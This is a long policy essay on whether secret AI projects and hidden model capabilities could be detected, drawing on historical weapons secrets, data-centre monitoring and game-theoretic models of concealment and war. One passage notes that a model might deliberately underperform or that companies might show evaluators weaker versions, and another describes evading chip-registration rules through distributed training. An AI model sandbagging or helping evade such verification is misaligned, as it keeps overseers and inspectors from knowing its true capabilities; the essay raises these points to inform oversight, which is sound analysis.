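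De Klerk ordered South Africa's nuclear bombs dismantled in February 1990. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 without mentioning them, which the treaty allowed. IAEA inspectors soon suspected a former weapons programme because South Africa had declared a large stock of weapon-grade uranium, but confidentiality rules stopped them from saying so publicly. Newspapers learned of the uranium anyway, and the ANC accused the government of hiding some of it. De Klerk announced the truth on 24 March 1993. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), a brief written the next day, judged that press reports and other scrutiny had probably compelled him to do so. The head of the state nuclear corporation said that the government had delayed because it feared inspections as confrontational as those in Iraq.

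South African officials had destroyed most of the classified documents by the day before the announcement. Inspectors could still check a good deal, as the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) explains. They examined thousands of operating records from the enrichment plant and compared the uranium that went in with what came out. An apparent discrepancy shrank as staff explained the plant's history, and the inspectors concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have made. They also matched serial numbers on surviving bomb components to the records. Unlike Iraq in 2003, South Africa had material that inspectors could weigh, a government that answered their questions, and no history of lying to them and being caught.

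### A hidden aircraft and a hidden idea

The F-117, an American attack aircraft that was difficult to see on radar, first flew in 1981, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988. The government had announced in 1980 that it was working on such "stealth" technology, so outsiders knew roughly what to look for, but not the aircraft's shape. In 1986 a model-kit company sold an imagined stealth fighter with the wrong shape. That July an F-117 crashed in California, and the Air Force closed off the area but still did not confirm that the aircraft existed. For years, pilots flew it only at night from a remote base in Nevada. Secrecy had made the aircraft harder to use, and the Air Force revealed it partly so that pilots could train in daylight.

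Ideas can be harder to keep exclusive than aircraft. Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, and much of the internet's security depends on it. James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, but GCHQ kept the work secret. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea independently in 1976, and a year later three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method as Cocks.

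GCHQ thus had its discovery to itself for six years and Cocks's method for four. It did not reveal its part until 1997, when the secret was only of historical interest. This supports Goldwasser's view that governments cannot contain mathematical discoveries, at least when people outside government are interested in the problem.

### Rivals and overseers compared

| Secret | When foreign rivals learned of it | When overseers at home learned of it | When the public learned of it |
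|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1941, from spies | Seven or eight members of Congress by 1944; Truman in April 1945 | August 1945 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Strong suspicion from 1980; much of the scale in 1989 | Gorbachev received a misleading account in May 1990 | 1992 |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Some suspicion before 1991; proof that summer | No independent overseers | 1991 |
| Iraq's destruction of its weapons | After the 2003 invasion | Many senior officers unsure until late 2002 | After the 2003 invasion |
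| South Africa's bombs | Test site found in 1977; number of bombs unknown | Parliament in March 1993 | March 1993 |
| F-117 | Unclear | A few members of Congress before 1988 | November 1988 |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | Unclear | Unclear | The idea in 1976; GCHQ's role in 1997 |

In the American and South African nuclear programmes, foreign rivals knew important facts years before most legislators did. This fits Kokotajlo's expectation about AI. The Soviet case fits it less well because Gorbachev may have known more than the documents show. Iraq is an exception because it hid a large enrichment programme from both foreign intelligence services and inspectors who visited regularly. It later failed to convince either group that it had disarmed.

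Even well-informed rivals often knew that a programme existed without knowing its size. The Americans suspected the Soviet programme for a decade and still underestimated it. They saw South Africa's test site but did not know how many bombs the country later built. A government that hides an AI system should therefore expect rivals to have some idea of it, though that idea may be badly mistaken.

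No legislature uncovered any of these secrets through its normal powers. Engel and Truman asked the right questions but got no answers. The facts came out through accidents, defectors, military defeat, leaks or voluntary government disclosure. IAEA inspectors did notice South Africa's uranium during routine work but could not tell the public what they suspected.

These cases are a biased sample, because nobody can study a programme that is still secret. If half of all secret programmes came to light within 15 years and the rest never did, historians would know only about the first half, and might wrongly conclude that no government can keep a secret for longer than 15 years. The record may also be biased in the other direction, making concealment look easier than it usually is, because few books are written about secrets that came out within weeks.

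Private companies build most frontier models, which could make secrets about AI harder to keep than secrets about these weapons in some ways and easier in others. Companies cannot jail an employee for talking, and their staff often move to competitors. In 1944, when Rayburn saw a congressman apparently telling a reporter about the bomb, he took the reporter aside and appealed to his patriotism, and the story never ran. A chief executive could not count on a reporter to respond that way. But a company with private investors does not need to ask a legislature for money. Engel could see that the army was spending heavily on something it would not explain, but legislators today may never vote on the budget of a secret AI project.

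Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Spies gave the Soviet Union a lot of information about the American design, but it still had to build reactors and factories, and did not test a bomb until August 1949. A thief who takes a model's weights needs only enough computers to run them. Easy copying also makes it harder to give up a secret system convincingly. South Africa could hand over its uranium for inspectors to weigh, but a developer cannot easily prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

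A lead of a few years would also matter more in AI. GCHQ's four- to six-year lead did little to change the history of cryptography, but one that long in AI would cover several generations of models.

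## Whether a hidden AI system can be detected

A large AI project needs a lot of electricity, as Iraq's uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya did, and it also needs chips, buildings and cooling equipment that are hard to conceal. These physical traces can help outsiders find a project they didn't know about. They are much less useful for working out what a well-known company's unreleased model can do, because a data centre that trains a secret model looks the same from above as one that runs a public chatbot.

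### The size of the physical trace

Suppose a government secretly trains a model on 100,000 H100s, a common AI chip designed by the American company Nvidia. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the project needs 140 megawatts. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision long used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the project gets 40% of that speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs

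100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

A project with 10,000 chips draws 14 megawatts and performs a tenth as many operations as one with 100,000 chips. Most frontier developers probably train with less precise 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and this could roughly double the number of operations each project performs.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. If trends continued, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The larger secret project could therefore train a model on the scale of early 2025, but today's biggest data centres have far more computing power. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s.

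| | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 14 MW | 140 MW | 946 MW, excluding cooling |
| Operations in 100 days at 40% use | 3.5 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^27 |
| Time to perform 10^26 operations | About 290 days | 29 days | Under 3 days |
| Approximate cost to build | $0.4 billion | $4 billion | $36 billion |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) notes that the leading data centres of mid-2024 had the power of only 100,000 H100s, and projects that the largest training run in late 2027 could use 2.5 million. A government that wanted to take the lead in secret would have to hide a much bigger project than the one in the example, or find much better training methods.

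### Chips, heat and money

Investigators could start with chip sales, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them. But many chips can still go missing through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, despite American export controls, with a median estimate of 660,000. Indictments and news reports account for only about 300,000. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled chips left no public trace, and those would be enough for three projects of 100,000 chips each.

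Estimates of a country's total computing power are too rough to fill this gap. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every known source, including smuggling and rented foreign computers, and arrived at the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s. A day later, ChinaTalk published a second estimate by Nick Corvino, who calculated how much computing power China's AI industry needs and got 2.8 million. The agreement lends some support to both figures, although Corvino knew the first one and said his method involved more guesswork. But the estimates still differ by the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, which could be enough for the whole secret project.

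Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which is harder to hide than a purchase because a large data centre usually has rows of fans or cooling towers outside. Epoch AI's researchers tell data centres from warehouses by looking in satellite images for this cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. They often begin with a tip. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and recognised the buildings from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across new Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for one of Meta's.

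The researchers also use this equipment to estimate a site's size. At a Google data centre in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. They think their estimates of how much power a site's computers use are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. But misidentifying cooling equipment can cause large errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they confused one type with another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

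By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A year earlier, the 13 American sites in the database had held about 15%. These figures are not the chance of finding a hidden project, because many of the sites belong to companies that announced them or applied for permits, and the researchers concentrate on the largest ones, mostly in the United States. An older Epoch database, described in Epoch AI's *Coverage*, covered Chinese companies particularly poorly. A secret site would be harder to find than the sites in the database, although an intelligence agency has informants and better satellite images than Epoch AI can buy.

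Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss data centres smaller than 100 megawatts. The owner of the 140-megawatt project could get below that size by dividing it into ten sites of 14 megawatts each. Some of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without having obvious cooling fans outside. A government could also avoid a suspicious electricity supply like Tarmiya's by putting its chips in a steelworks that already uses a lot of power. For reasons like these, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends combining satellite images with other methods of checking international agreements.

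Spending can also reveal a project. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy AI chips for American spy agencies, after current and former officials disclosed it. The sum is about twice what the 100,000-chip project would cost to build. The public learned about the purchase, but not about any model the agencies might run on the chips.

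The people who work on a hidden project could also reveal it. Only a few hundred researchers may be critical to frontier AI development, so a rival could notice if several of them left their jobs and stopped appearing at conferences. This clue will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research. Construction workers and technicians would still know that a data centre existed, even if nobody told them what it was for.

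### How the trace shrinks

Better methods and chips reduce the resources needed to train a model of a given ability. CNAS, an American think tank, once projected that the cost would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold each year. If power needs fell equally fast, a 140-megawatt project would need only 35 megawatts a year later and 9 megawatts a year after that. They would probably fall more slowly, because part of the saving comes from cheaper chips, which do not necessarily use less power. These improvements make it easier to hide a project that matches last year's best model than one that is ahead of the competition, because open projects can use the same improvements on many more chips.

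A developer can also divide the work among many small sites that exchange results over the internet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, found a loophole of this kind in its own draft treaty. The treaty would make owners register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. A developer could evade this rule by spreading a training run across thousands of smaller groups and, if inspectors found one, denying that it was part of anything larger.

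A MIRI researcher then simulated such networks, using published experiments to predict their performance at larger scales. The institute responded by adding a limit on the chips' memory. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this limit would nearly double a cheater's costs and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of locations, and any technician might report the project. MIRI concludes that an evader would be very unlikely to keep the project secret. This conclusion depends on a treaty with inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and an early count of the world's chips. No such treaty exists, and a company could open many small data centres today without breaking any such rule.

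Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to train the model. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips drawing about 18 kilowatts could hold one copy. Using thousands of copies for research would take far more hardware, but a spy agency could fit the hardware for a few copies in one room. The thief might also improve the model. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that other countries might get very little notice if someone could make an existing model dangerous with a little more training.

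### Estimates of the chance of detection

Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of finding a covert AI project, because nobody knows how many have gone unnoticed. Barnett and Scher of MIRI list what researchers would need to find out first, including how many chips governments could not quickly locate and how long a country would need to build a secret data centre. They think that countries can probably see much of one another's AI development now, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. They suggest tracking every AI chip early on, and perhaps banning data centres in bunkers and submarines. One guess from within MIRI is that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape even a determined international effort. With 10,000, a cheater could run only the smaller project in the example, but with 500,000 it could run five of the larger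 one.

Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint American and Chinese slowdown, the two governments would together control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through customer records. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by someone who helped write the plan, reports the developers' estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid recursive self-improvement.

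The world had roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, so 1.5% would have been 225,000. That looks optimistic next to Epoch AI's smuggling estimates, the lowest of which is 290,000, or about 2% of the world total. Sellers' records would not lead inspectors to the smuggled chips, but inspectors could still find many of them if their owners had installed them in large data centres.

The estimate of a decade is based on the small number of chips a hidden project would have. In one version of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with 200 million. The project would need less time if it could steal better training methods, and much less if it could steal the weights of an advanced model. Under Plan A, the countries would try to limit this risk by making progress mainly through more chips, because methods leak more easily.

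In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) made the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better methods might rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do. They still thought that countries could verify rules about AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Each country would install special monitoring hardware in its data centres, and together they would build a trusted facility that could check the results without exposing secrets.

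The plan would be most useful to a government that wanted to prove it was following the rules. Other states can learn the broad outline of a country's investment in chips and power by watching from outside, but Harack and colleagues say these states cannot reliably learn in detail what the country's computers are doing.

### What a known company's unreleased model can do

The same limit applies to companies. Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in less than three days, so its size doesn't show whether anyone has trained one large model there or several. Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a data centre or how much of it, because AI companies keep many rental deals secret. An analyst could estimate how much computing power a company has left after serving its customers. But the analyst would have to guess how much computing a model uses per answer, and the company could say it was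 using the spare chips for ordinary experiments.

Outsiders therefore depend mostly on leaks and insiders, as they did with Claude Mythos and with the stronger models that Axios reported in November 2026. But someone who only posts online that an intelligence explosion has begun may convince few people, because others have so often exaggerated what AI can do. Records of the model's work or a large collection of internal messages would be more persuasive. A company could also spread false rumours so that people stop believing real leaks.

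Employees who want to warn the government may not know how, and legal protection alone would not solve this problem. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagined a company whose newest system makes its AI research ten times faster. Some employees worry about national security but don't know whom to contact or when officials would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues recommended that officials interview employees regularly, run a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, and place inspectors inside companies, as the government does at nuclear power plants. An inspector could learn far more about a model than satellite images would show, and would not have to wait for someone to risk their career.

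Even an inspector could be misled about how capable a company's AI is. Barnett and Scher point out that a company could give outside evaluators a weaker version of its model, make little effort to bring out dangerous abilities, or leave important results out of its report. A model might also underperform on purpose. To rule these out, an inspector would need to see the company's internal tests and confirm that the model they are examining is the one its staff use.

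Foreign spies may already have some of this information. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), China is probably not the only foreign power to have penetrated American AI laboratories. If so, a rival government might have read internal test results that American legislators have never seen. It would have little reason to publish them. Britain and the United States likewise did not make public what Pasechnik told them.

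Unexplained achievements are another clue. Outsiders learned something about unreleased models from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the break-in at Hugging Face. But Anthropic's researcher chose to publish the proof, and a company that wanted to hide its best model could withhold such results or credit them to its human researchers. Outsiders therefore can't rule out a hidden, highly capable model just because they haven't seen surprising results.

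Gaps in publication reveal less now than they did to Flerov, because AI companies already withhold much of their research. They used to be more open. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI described the design, training and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and that Google published extensive research in 2022 on how models improve with more data and computing power.

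### Whether an intelligence explosion could stay secret

Some people think outsiders would notice an intelligence explosion even if the company responsible tried to hide it. The company might need tens of billions of dollars, and investors would want to know what they were paying for. Rivals would see it ordering chips and hiring researchers, and would probably hear rumours from its staff. Only a few companies are close enough to the frontier to attempt one, so governments and rivals know which ones to watch.

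A company could still hide an intelligence explosion by doing most of the visible work beforehand. Companies are already building enormous data centres, and outsiders would not see a change if one shifted chips from serving customers to research. It could keep earning money from older models and tell investors only that business was good. If the explosion lasted a few months, it might be over before anyone outside had pieced the evidence together.

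The company would also need fewer people. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people reveals it is then

1 − 0.999^*n*.

If each person who knows about a hidden AI system independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 86% for 2,000 people but 10% for 100. AI systems could shrink this group by replacing many of the junior researchers who might otherwise talk. The company can read everything these systems write and erase their memories, and it could use other AI systems to look for leaks among the remaining staff. In practice, people do not decide independently, and someone who sees something frightening is much more likely to speak up than someone guarding an ordinary trade secret.

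Events in 2026 give some support to each side. Bitcoin fell sharply only after the NSA's announcement about encryption in December, so the market had not fully reacted to the companies' discoveries while they were secret. But two of the leading AI companies could not stop more than two dozen people from telling a reporter about their unreleased models. A large company would probably struggle to hide for a whole year that something extraordinary was happening, but it could more easily hide for several months how capable its systems had become, especially if only a small team worked with them.

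## Whether hidden capability makes war more likely

A rival that underestimates a hidden AI system may turn down a settlement it would otherwise have accepted. Political scientists have studied the same problem with armies and missiles. Their models give fairly exact conditions under which hidden strength leads to war, but under other conditions revealing it is more dangerous.

### How a secret can prevent a deal

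War is destructive, so two governments that could foresee its result would both do better to agree on that result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fail to do so even when their leaders are rational and consider the losses. He found two convincing reasons: private information that a government has a motive to hide or exaggerate, and commitment problems.

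Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100 to each of them, and a war would cost each side 10. A has a secret AI system that gives it an 80% chance of winning. B knows nothing about the system and thinks A's chance is 50%.

A expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from fighting, so it wants at least 70. B expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, so it will let A have at most 60. No division satisfies both, so they fight. If B knew the true odds, it would expect only 10 from a war and would give up as much as 90. Any deal that gave A between 70 and 90 would then be better for both sides than fighting.

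A smaller hidden advantage would still allow a deal. If A's true chance of winning were 65%, it would expect 55 from a war and would accept B's offer of 60. In this model, a hidden advantage rules out a deal only if B underestimates A's chance by more than the two sides' combined war costs divided by the prize, which here is 20 percentage points.

A can't solve the problem by announcing that it is strong. It would say the same if its chance of winning were only 50%, because a rival that believed the claim would offer more. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. Fearon notes that the warnings had little effect because German leaders knew the Russians had a reason to exaggerate. The German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A therefore has to show B something that a weaker country could not fake.

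### When it pays to stay silent

Suppose A proves its strength by breaking into one of B's military networks. B now believes A but also repairs the weakness, which lowers A's chance of winning to 55%. B then expects 35 from a war, so it will give A at most 65. A expects 70 if it keeps the secret and fights, so it says nothing and the two countries go to war.

Let *p* be A's chance of winning if it keeps the secret, *q* its chance after disclosure, *V* the value of the prize, and *c*_A and *c*_B the costs of war to each side. Fighting with the secret intact is worth *pV* − *c*_A to A, and the best deal it can get after disclosure is worth *qV* + *c*_B. A therefore does better to conceal if

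*p* − *q* > (*c*_A + *c*_B)/*V*.

In the example, disclosure lowers A's chance of winning by 0.25, which is more than the war costs divided by the prize (0.20), so A conceals. If disclosure had lowered its chance only to 65%, A could have got as much as 75 by disclosing and would have had reason to do so.

Fearon did not derive this rule, and wrote that nobody had yet worked out the theory of how concealment leads to disagreements about strength. But he found a condition of the same form for surprise attacks. No peaceful settlement is stable if striking first instead of second raises a country's chance of winning by more than the combined war costs divided by the value of the prize.

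The rule favours disclosure too much in one respect, because it assumes that A gets the best deal B would accept. If the two sides instead split the savings from avoiding war equally, A gains by disclosing only if this lowers its chance of winning by less than 10 percentage points.

The rule also suggests that hidden AI is more likely to lead to limited conflict than to open war, although limited conflict can escalate. If war would cause each side losses of 60, as it might between nuclear powers, fighting would be worth only 20 to A, even with its 80% chance of success, and A would settle. If the two sides were fighting with sabotage and computer attacks that caused each of them losses of only 2, A would conceal its system whenever disclosure lowered its chance of success by more than 4 points.

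Fearon's main historical example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had told them this, and explaining its plans would have made those plans less effective. Japan had repeatedly offered to compromise, so better information might have prevented the war. However, Russian leaders also found it hard to take the Japanese army seriously.

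Most secrets, however, do not lead to war. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute becomes a war is like explaining why a coin landed on heads. Fearon's model can show that hidden AI raises the risk of war, but it can't predict which crisis will end in fighting.

### What a government can afford to reveal

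A government loses more by disclosing some abilities than others. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a method of disabling missiles by hacking may stop working once the enemy learns of it and repairs the flaw. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) compares weapons that depend on secrecy to the one in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, which fails to deter an attack because the Soviets have not told anyone about it. Unlike those weapons, the film's machine would have worked just as well after being disclosed.

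*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) finds that governments are more willing to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it and if the rival might struggle to counter it. Both conditions narrow the gap between *p* and *q* in the rule above.

In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Austin Long describes the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the tracking gave the United States a warning of war that it could hardly get in any other way. American officials kept it secret because the Soviets could have countered it fairly easily. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, revealed it to the Soviets, who then built longer-range missiles that let their submarines stay close to home. The United States needed years to recover some of its ability to track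 them.

By the 1980s, American officials believed that the Soviets would find it very hard to build quieter submarines. They discussed the tracking of Soviet submarines openly, including in testimony to Congress, hoping to convince the Soviets that competing was hopeless. Long thinks this was fairly effective, though nobody can know what the Soviets would have done otherwise.

A government that reveals a hidden ability during a crisis may get its way, but its rival can then repair the weakness that the ability exploits and reopen the dispute later. Long therefore sees more use for disclosure in ordinary peacetime competition, when it can influence what a rival decides to build. In a crisis, the government would need a settlement that its rival could not easily reverse.

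A government usually loses less by disclosing that it has a powerful AI system than by disclosing a particular attack. A rival that learns of an attack can fix the flaw it exploits. To counter a more capable model, the rival would have to build or steal one of its own, or disconnect important systems from the networks the model could reach.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, similarly argues that a government can show what a weapon does while withholding the technical details. A government could prove that it had a very capable AI system by inviting a rival to choose hard mathematical problems and then publishing solutions that a computer can check. This would reveal little about how the system worked, but it would also be weak evidence of military strength, since a model that is excellent at mathematics might not help much in a war.

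Governments can also mislead rivals about the details of a capability they have revealed. Green and Long report that in the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective, but apparently fed them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. But a government known for such deception will find it harder to be believed when it tells the truth, for instance when it says it has stopped a project.

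Complete secrecy can make an AI system less useful in war. Holmes points out that people use a weapon badly if they have never practised with it in realistic conditions. An army that kept an AI planning system secret from most of its officers might discover the system's faults only after the fighting began. In that case, the government would have overestimated its chances of winning.

### Attacks provoked by knowledge or suspicion

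Disclosure can start a war if it shows that a country will soon become much stronger. Suppose A and B are equally strong and have evenly divided a territory worth 100, and B's losses from fighting would be worth 10. A is building an AI system that will raise its chance of winning to 90%. Once the system works, B will expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from a war, so A will be able to take everything. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40.

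A expects only 40 from a war now and would promise B a permanent share of 45 to avoid one. Both would be better off, but nothing would hold A to the promise once the system was ready, which makes this a commitment problem. Fearon emphasises that B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion. He adds that a rising country can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away or limiting some of its new strength.

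A might conclude that it should build the system in secret. Debs and Monteiro (2014) explain in *Known Unknowns* why this can also lead to war. If everyone can see whether a country is building up its strength, the threat of a preventive attack deters it and peace prevails. In the example, A knows that an open project would lead to a war worth 40 to it, less than the 50 it already has, so it does not start the project.

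If A could hide the project, it would be tempted to pursue it, because success would bring it 100. B knows this and may attack without proof. Let *s* be the chance, in B's view, that A has a secret project. If B waits, it keeps 50 if there is no project and gets nothing if there is, so waiting is worth 50(1 − *s*). B expects 40 from attacking, so attacking is better for B when *s* is above 20%. At 25%, for example, B would attack even though it thought A probably had no project.

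A country with no secret AI project may struggle to prove it, just as Iraq struggled in 2003 to prove that it had no weapons of mass destruction. This would be especially hard for a government with a well-known AI industry, because it could not point to a lack of chips or expertise.

B's suspicion is less dangerous if B doubts the project would succeed. If B thinks a secret system has only a 50% chance of working, it should wait unless *s* is above 40%. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a study of how countries estimate future shifts in power, is consistent with this. It concludes that commitment problems remain a cause of war, but that models predict too many wars when they assume countries know exactly how power will shift. Governments today disagree widely about how much military power advanced AI will bring, which probably makes them less willing to attack, but their doubts may fade as the systems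 improve. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong essay, argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

### Why countries rarely agree to inspections

Inspections could in principle remove the suspicion. If B could look wherever it wanted, it would find any secret project, and A would have no reason to start one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries seldom make arms control agreements because inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help the inspecting country win a war. The paper calls this the transparency–security trade-off.

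In their model, a country that cheats succeeds in any one period with probability *λ*, and everyone then sees its new weapon. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side detects the attempt with probability *τ*. The cheat therefore loses the benefits of the agreement with probability *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). Leaving out the model's discount for delay, the country has no reason to cheat secretly if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*,

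where *S* is the most that the agreement can offer it for complying, *G* is what it gains from a successful project and *k* is the cost of trying.

Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. Monitoring then has to detect at least 44% of unfinished attempts if a secret project has a 10% chance of success in each period, and at least 76% if the chance is 15%. Suppose also that monitoring able to detect more than 60% would expose enough military secrets to tempt the inspecting country to attack. An agreement would then be possible when the chance of success is 10% but not when it is 15%. AI research that speeds itself up would raise *λ*, so an agreement might become harder to make as the need for it grew.

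In this model, if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, the two countries could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a deal would leave neither country worse off and would save both the cost of an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman support the theory with historical cases. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement limited only large warships, which governments could count through spying. During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without sending inspectors. The arms races in their study account for nearly 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But domestic politics and distrust also affected these negotiations,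 so it is hard to say how many would have succeeded if inspections had been harmless.

The trade-off is mild when inspectors need to visit only a few large sites that contain no other secrets. AI data centres are large, but they may hold valuable weights, customers' data and military software. A government could make inspections safer by keeping its military systems in separate buildings. The trusted facility that Harack and colleagues propose could check results without exposing the rest of what a data centre holds.

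### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers think rivals can deter one another without a treaty, provided they can see one another's projects. The best-known argument for this is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that the expectation of sabotage should discourage everyone from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

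Rivals would begin with spying and hidden interference, and could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a larger war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities.

In the example with A and B, deterrence depends heavily on detection. Suppose B finds a secret project with probability *d* and attacks if it does. A then expects 40*d* + 100(1 − *d*) from starting the project, compared with 50 from doing nothing, so A is deterred only if *d* is at least 5/6, or about 83%. If B would find the project only half the time, A would expect 70 and go ahead.

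In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubted that rivals would see enough of each other's AI progress for deterrence to work. He argued that they might watch chips and data centres but miss a better algorithm that needed less hardware, or have too little time to react to a sudden advance. They might also mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance and attack without cause.

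Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in the magazine AI Frontiers to critics of the strategy. They argued that a serious attempt would require so many chips and people that foreign intelligence services would probably notice, and that deterrence can work with imperfect information.

The reply is convincing for very large projects that a government tries to hide entirely. It is weaker for a company that quietly uses an existing data centre for something new, since rivals would have to rely on spies inside the company to detect it. Deterrence would then work best if AI companies had poor security, and efforts to protect their weights from theft would also make it harder for other governments to tell whether they needed to worry.

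Even good intelligence can produce many false alarms. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A has a secret project. Its spies raise an alarm 85% of the time if there is one and 15% of the time if there is not. After an alarm, the chance that A really has a project is

(0.1 × 0.85)/(0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.15) ≈ 39%.

This is well above the 20% at which B would attack, even though A is probably innocent. If B could choose limited sabotage instead of war, it would have even less reason to wait for better evidence. A government that expected such mistakes might want to show its rivals more. But a government that was really making a bid for dominance would have a strong motive to hide it, because rivals can only sabotage projects they notice.

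### Hiding, racing and restraint

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that secrecy could protect a government that is trying to build superintelligence first. They assume, as people who favour such a race do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A rival would then have good reason to attack a project that was close to success. They argue that an American project could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if those rivals thought they could win the race, or if the United States could deceive them about its progress. Governments that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, and a race that both sides expected to win would be too close to leave time for safety.

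They consider deception unlikely to work because a project would leave physical traces. They also argue that better security can backfire. Theft lets rivals keep pace and limits the leader's advantage, so rivals who can no longer steal the research have more reason to attack. Moving the work into a few well-guarded sites would protect it from spies but make it easier to bomb.

Katzke and Futerman think governments could instead agree to hold back, because each would prefer mutual restraint to winning a dangerous race. They illustrate this with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *r* expects 10*r* from restraint and 2*r* + (1 − *r*) from racing. Restraint is better if *r* is above 1/9, so inspections would not need to be very reliable.

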